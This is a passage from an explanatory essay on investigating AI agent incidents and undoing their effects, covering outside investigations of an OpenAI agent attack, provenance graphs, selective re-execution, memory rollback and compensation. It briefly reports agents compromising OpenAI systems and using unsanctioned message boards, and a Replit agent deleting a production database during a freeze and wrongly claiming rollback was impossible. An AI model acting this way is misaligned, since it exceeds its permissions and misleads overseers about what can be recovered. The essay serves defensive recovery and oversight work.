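METR also wants investigators to be able to search the training data for evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour. In the OpenAI case, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose or two related events that Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* mentions. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The outside report therefore can't show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

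Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, disagreed about how useful *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* was. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and thought that using one of the models involved to read the logs would fail badly if the models were conspiring. Another objected to calling the work independent, since OpenAI could remove material from the report and decline to invite METR next time. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and said the result was much better than having only the company's own account.

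METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing else important to the conclusions. They also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Readers can reasonably trust what the report states while suspecting that this concern softened its tone.

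Self-reporting depends even more on trust. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed in August, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had also let a copy of Mythos 5 search its internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and the model's objections included that the company had redacted an incident that revealed a lot about the model's alignment. Anthropic published the criticism but kept the incident redacted. It has released the transcript of the PyPI incident, however, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case.

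Common Dreams, a news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. As far as they know, everyone who examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent. Casar's letter to Anthropic lists questions that the company had failed to answer fully the first time, which shows how little a request can achieve without such powers.

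Voluntary access let the METR team start work eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while a legal dispute over access could have taken much longer. A public body would also need people and computing power to read logs on this scale, and it might well use the same AI readers. But it could choose its own questions, publish without a company's approval, and require companies to preserve logs and models as soon as an incident comes to light. OpenAI says it encrypted HPIM, which suggests the model still exists, so a public body could perhaps order the company to let investigators run it.

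## Tracing and undoing what was built on an error

Suppose the shop traces its double refunds to the rule "retry until confirmed" and deletes it. By then, 40 runs have had the rule in their input. The harness has stored those runs, a model has inferred six new rules from them, and those rules have guided another 120 runs. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the other six or undo the 160 affected runs.

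"Affected" means only that a run had one of the seven rules in its input. If payments time out in 5% of runs, about eight of the 160 had a reason to use the rule. Those eight may have overpaid by €80 each, or €640 in total. The other 152 probably did their work correctly, but the shop has to find all 160 before it can pick out the eight. It also has to deal with the six rules and with any accounts or forecasts that include the extra payments.

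### Following the links

A provenance graph shows what each step read, what it wrote and what depends on what. Its nodes are items such as runs, rules, files and payments, and each arrow leads from an item to something that used it. Part of the shop's graph might look like this:

```
rule 1 → run 17 → second refund → monthly accounts → stock forecast
rule 1 → run 17 → rule 4 → run 63 → second supplier payment
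```

To find everything downstream of rule 1, a program does the following:

1. It puts rule 1 on a list.
2. It takes an item from the list and looks up everything that used it.
3. It adds any of these items that are not yet on the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has looked up every item on the list.

The graph must record each version of a file as a separate item. Otherwise, a payment that entered the accounts on Tuesday would cause the search to flag a forecast that used them the previous Sunday.

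*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) builds such a graph from user inputs, execution steps and memory records. It takes the links from identifiers that the agent's software logs, so no model has to guess them, but it works only with software that logs these identifiers. *MAP-Graph* (2026) does something similar for memory shared by several agents. Each new record carries the identifiers of the memories and sources that the agent used to write it, so the harness can trace the record back to a bad source before showing it to another agent.

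Once the search has found an affected memory, the harness has to decide whether agents may still see it. *PACMI* (2026) labels a memory as stale if new evidence directly contradicts it, and excludes a memory from retrieval if it was derived from one that no longer holds. The shop could exclude all six derived rules this way while it checks whether any are worth keeping.

### Missing links and coarse links

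A search can miss affected work if links are missing from the record. If the harness records each link with 90% probability, independently of the others, a search would follow all three links from rule 1 to run 63 only 73% of the time (0.9³). The search is more likely to find an item that several paths lead to, and it would be unlikely to miss a rule inferred from ten affected runs. But the harness can't record a link when a manager reads the stock forecast and phones a supplier.

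*MemShift* (2026) notes that even a complete list of what an agent read only approximates what its decision depended on. One reason is that a decision may depend on an option the agent never looked at. Suppose the supplier agent buys from the first company that offers jackets for under €50 and never opens the second company's price list. If the first price turns out to be wrong, the agent needs the second list to correct its choice, but the graph has no link to it. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) found that graphs built from an agent's recorded reads can omit such alternatives.

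A language model can look for dependencies that the log doesn't record. In *TRACE* (2026), one step identifies earlier statements that a new observation might undermine, and a second step checks each one. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an earlier travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so the method can miss dependencies.

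Coarse links cause the opposite problem. All the shop's agents read and write the payment ledger. If the graph treats the ledger as a single item, one wrong payment on Tuesday makes every later run that reads it suspect. Linking each run only to the orders it looked up would keep most of those runs from being flagged. Summaries can have the same effect. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a summary inherits the lowest trust level of its inputs, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or recording a source for each claim.

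Within a single run, it is hard to link a step to only the specific earlier steps it depends on, because the model receives the whole history at each step. *CausalFlow* assumes that every step depends on all earlier ones, so changing one step means rerunning all the later ones. This avoids missing any affected steps, but it means repeating most of the run if the error came early.

Taser, an older system for repairing computers after a break-in, offered four settings that differed in which kinds of link they ignored. In a comparison on six attacks, no setting handled all six correctly. The setting that followed every link undid legitimate work each time, and the one that ignored the most links missed part of the attack in four cases.

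### Undoing one action and rerunning what depended on it

Restoring a backup from before a break-in also deletes everything that legitimate users have done since. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system designed to avoid this loss. Retro tries to produce the state the computer would have reached without the attack.

While the computer runs normally, Retro logs each program's actions and regularly saves the state of the files. After an administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the files that this action changed and removes the action from the history. It then reruns later actions whose inputs have changed, using the corrected inputs. If their outputs change too, it also reruns the actions that used those outputs. It skips any action whose relevant inputs are the same as before.

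In one attack, the intruder changed the administrator's password. Every login reads the password file, so following every link would have meant repairing 430 processes and 274 files. Retro checked whether each login had used the changed entry, so it had to repair only one process and four files.

Retro repaired the damage in all ten test scenarios. Six needed no human input, and in two the administrator only had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker. In the other two, people had to redo some work by hand, because Retro couldn't replay one side of a network connection without the other. Recording slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. For the most demanding workloads, the slowdown was 89–127% and the logs took up 100–150 gigabytes a day.

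Retro needs someone to find the first bad action. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Retro's successor, Warp, which needs only a corrected version of the faulty code. Warp uses the corrected code to rerun past requests that used the faulty code, then compares the results. It repairs the database only when a result differs, and reruns whatever depended on the old result.

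On a wiki with 5,000 simulated users, Warp repaired one attack by rerunning 14 of 50,011 page visits. This took 48 seconds, while the original workload had used almost two and a half hours of processor time. Two other attacks, tested with 100 users, affected nearly everything, so Warp had to rerun every page visit, which took more than nine times as long as the original workload.

Some actions make no sense after the repair, such as a user's edit to a page that the attacker had created. Warp queues these conflicts and prompts the user to resolve them at the next login. In a test with eight affected users, none had a conflict when the attacker had only added text to a page, but all eight did when the attacker had overwritten it.

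Repair is harder when many programs write to the same database at once, because it is difficult to tell which request caused which change (Peng, Ma and colleagues, *ANCORA*, 2025). The shop's 50 agents create the same problem unless every change is labelled with the identifier of the run that made it. The shop's repair also extends to systems it doesn't control. In *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich built a system that passes repairs from one web service to another, even when some are temporarily unavailable.

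### When the rerun step is a language model

Retro saves work by skipping actions whose inputs haven't changed. Removing a bad rule changes the input of all 160 affected runs, so this method would have to rerun all of them, even the 152 or so in which no payment timed out.

Rerunning all of them could introduce new mistakes. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting each run wrong, 160 reruns would produce 1.6 new errors on average, mostly in work that was right the first time. Chandra and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with ordinary software that didn't always behave the same way. With such software, Warp can guarantee only that the repaired state will be one of several possible states, which may include changes unrelated to the attack.

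It's better to keep the original result unless it was wrong. If a rerun of a refund pays the same amount to the same account but words the message to the customer differently, it shouldn't trigger further repairs. Mandl and colleagues call two results process-equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. For a refund, these properties might be the order, the recipient and the total paid.

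Retro's developers did something similar for Alice, a legitimate user whose account the administrator had created after the attacker's. With the attacker's account gone, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun her whole session. To avoid this, they made Retro try her original number first.

The shop can often find and correct the errors without rerunning the agent. Comparing the ledger with the orders shows which of the 160 runs paid twice, and ordinary software can recalculate the accounts. The shop needs a model only to redo work that involved judgment, such as the stock forecast. As with a replay, any rerun should use a test copy of the payment service.

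Retinraj measured how much selective repair saves when a model makes the repairs. After a fact changed, the model received either the full context or only the parts that a dependency graph marked as relevant. GPT-6.1 Sol produced a correct plan every time with both, and the graph cut the estimated total cost by only 4%. GPT-6 Luna was correct 99.6% of the time with the full context but only 84.8% with the graph. The test used 60 workflows with explicit steps, so the graph might do worse when steps are less explicit. For a task that fits in the model's input, providing the full context again may be the better choice.

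### Rolling back memory and files

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's memory reversible by saving a complete snapshot at every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier point, and the system searches short descriptions of the saved versions for the right one. On a benchmark of long conversations, its first choice was correct for only 20.5% of requests, and the right version was among its top five for 38.9%. A harness that has a record of when the bad rule was saved should therefore request the version by its identifier instead of describing it.

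Rolling back the model's memory worked much better than telling it to ignore what it had learned since. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a rollback and 2.3% with only the instruction, based on how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct ones. This is a small, old model, and a current one would probably follow the instruction better.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole memory has the same drawback as restoring a backup, because if the shop returns to the version before rule 1, it loses every good lesson saved since. The shop could keep those lessons by marking only the seven bad rules as revoked, but this works only if the memory system stops returning revoked rules. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this on five major memory systems, and none enforced revocation in every case. Two ranked the revoked record above the current one in every scenario, and agents using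 those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. After revoking the rules, the shop should search the memory as an agent would and check that they don't come up.

For files, the harness can let the agent work on a copy and replace the originals only after a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines this with an outbox that holds emails and other outward actions until the whole task has passed. Rolling back local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. The restore command of Git, a common version control tool, left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track, and the task could not continue in any trial. With a clean-up command added, the task could continue in 12 of 15 trials.

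Chen and colleagues also wrote 45 tasks in which an agent would break a policy, for example by putting a secret from a log file into a message. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The tasks suited Cordon's design, since many of the violations could be detected only by looking at several steps together. The outbox can't hold every action until the end, because an agent may need the result of one action, such as a payment confirmation, before it can take the next step. Cordon can't roll back a payment once it has gone out.

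### Compensation

If a payment has gone out, the shop can still ask for the money back. This is called compensation: a second action makes up for the first without erasing it. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem used this idea in a method called the saga. A saga divides a long task into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and each step that may need undoing has a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. If step 4 fails, the system carries out C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

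Suppose a customer exchanges a jacket for a cheaper one. The shop reserves the new jacket, refunds the €20 difference and books a courier. If the booking fails, the shop reclaims the €20 and then releases the jacket. A programmer has to define these compensating actions in advance, including what happens if one fails. Reclaiming a refund can also time out, so they need idempotency keys too.

Compensation rarely restores the original situation exactly. The customer's bank statement shows both payments, the customer may have spent the money, and the shop may have to pay a fee. Compensation can also differ in kind from the harm. In an example from University of Washington course notes, a university offered free credit monitoring after a data breach. The notes' other example is closer to a reversal, since orders were cancelled after the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Retro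 compensates for false information by emailing users the difference between what their screen showed and what it should have shown.

The original saga handles a task that fails partway through. By the time someone discovers a bad rule, other work may depend on the completed tasks, so the shop also needs the provenance graph to find what used the old figures.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Side effects fall into three groups:

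| Kind of effect | Example | What the shop needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent overwrites a product description | A saved copy of the old description |
| Compensable | An agent pays a refund twice | A way to reclaim the money |
| Irreversible | An agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, who reads it | A check before sending |

Whether a command is reversible can depend on the situation. For example, deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. Vanlightly describes a case in which an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and recovered the data. The harness should therefore classify commands using a list that people maintain and test, rather than relying on what the agent believes.

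Information can't be taken back once someone has read it. Warp can show which users an attacker's data theft affected, and an administrator can change stolen passwords, but the attacker still has the data. Decisions are just as hard to reverse once someone has acted on them. If the bad forecast led the shop to order too few coats in October, correcting it in January doesn't bring back the customers who bought elsewhere. Removing the malicious package from PyPI also didn't help the 15 machines that had already installed it.

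A complete log can't change any of this, which is a strong argument for checking irreversible actions before they happen. Shah and Kathrotia note that on live websites, where an agent can't take back a submitted form, some harnesses predict the result of an action before allowing it. Mandl and colleagues argue that an effect may need to be controlled in advance if nobody can reverse or compensate for it.

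However, checking every action would remove much of the benefit of automation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, asking for approval and always granting it made tasks 23% slower on average, and a person reading each request would probably have taken longer. Mandl and colleagues also see no need for a check after every model call, since many differences between runs don't matter to later steps.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when the shop compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Suppose 2% of €80 refunds go to the wrong person and the shop recovers half of that money. The expected loss is €0.80 per refund (0.02 × 0.5 × 80). A two-minute check by an employee paid €30 an hour costs €1, which is more than it saves even if it catches every error. For a €2,000 payment to a new account, with the same error rate and no chance of recovery, the expected loss is €40, so the check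 is clearly worthwhile. An automatic comparison with the ledger costs almost nothing, so the shop can run it on every payment.

Delaying an action can take less work than having a person approve it. If the harness holds outgoing emails and refunds for an hour, the shop can cancel them without compensating anyone. The hourly comparison of payments with orders would then catch most double refunds before the money left. A delay works less well when a customer is waiting for an answer or the agent needs the result to continue.

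Sorting actions one at a time also underestimates the damage repeated errors can do. The shop can reclaim one refund with an email, but it may not have enough staff to reclaim five thousand, and some customers won't reply. A compensable action can become practically irreversible when repeated many times, so the daily cap on refunds should be no higher than what the shop could realistically recover.
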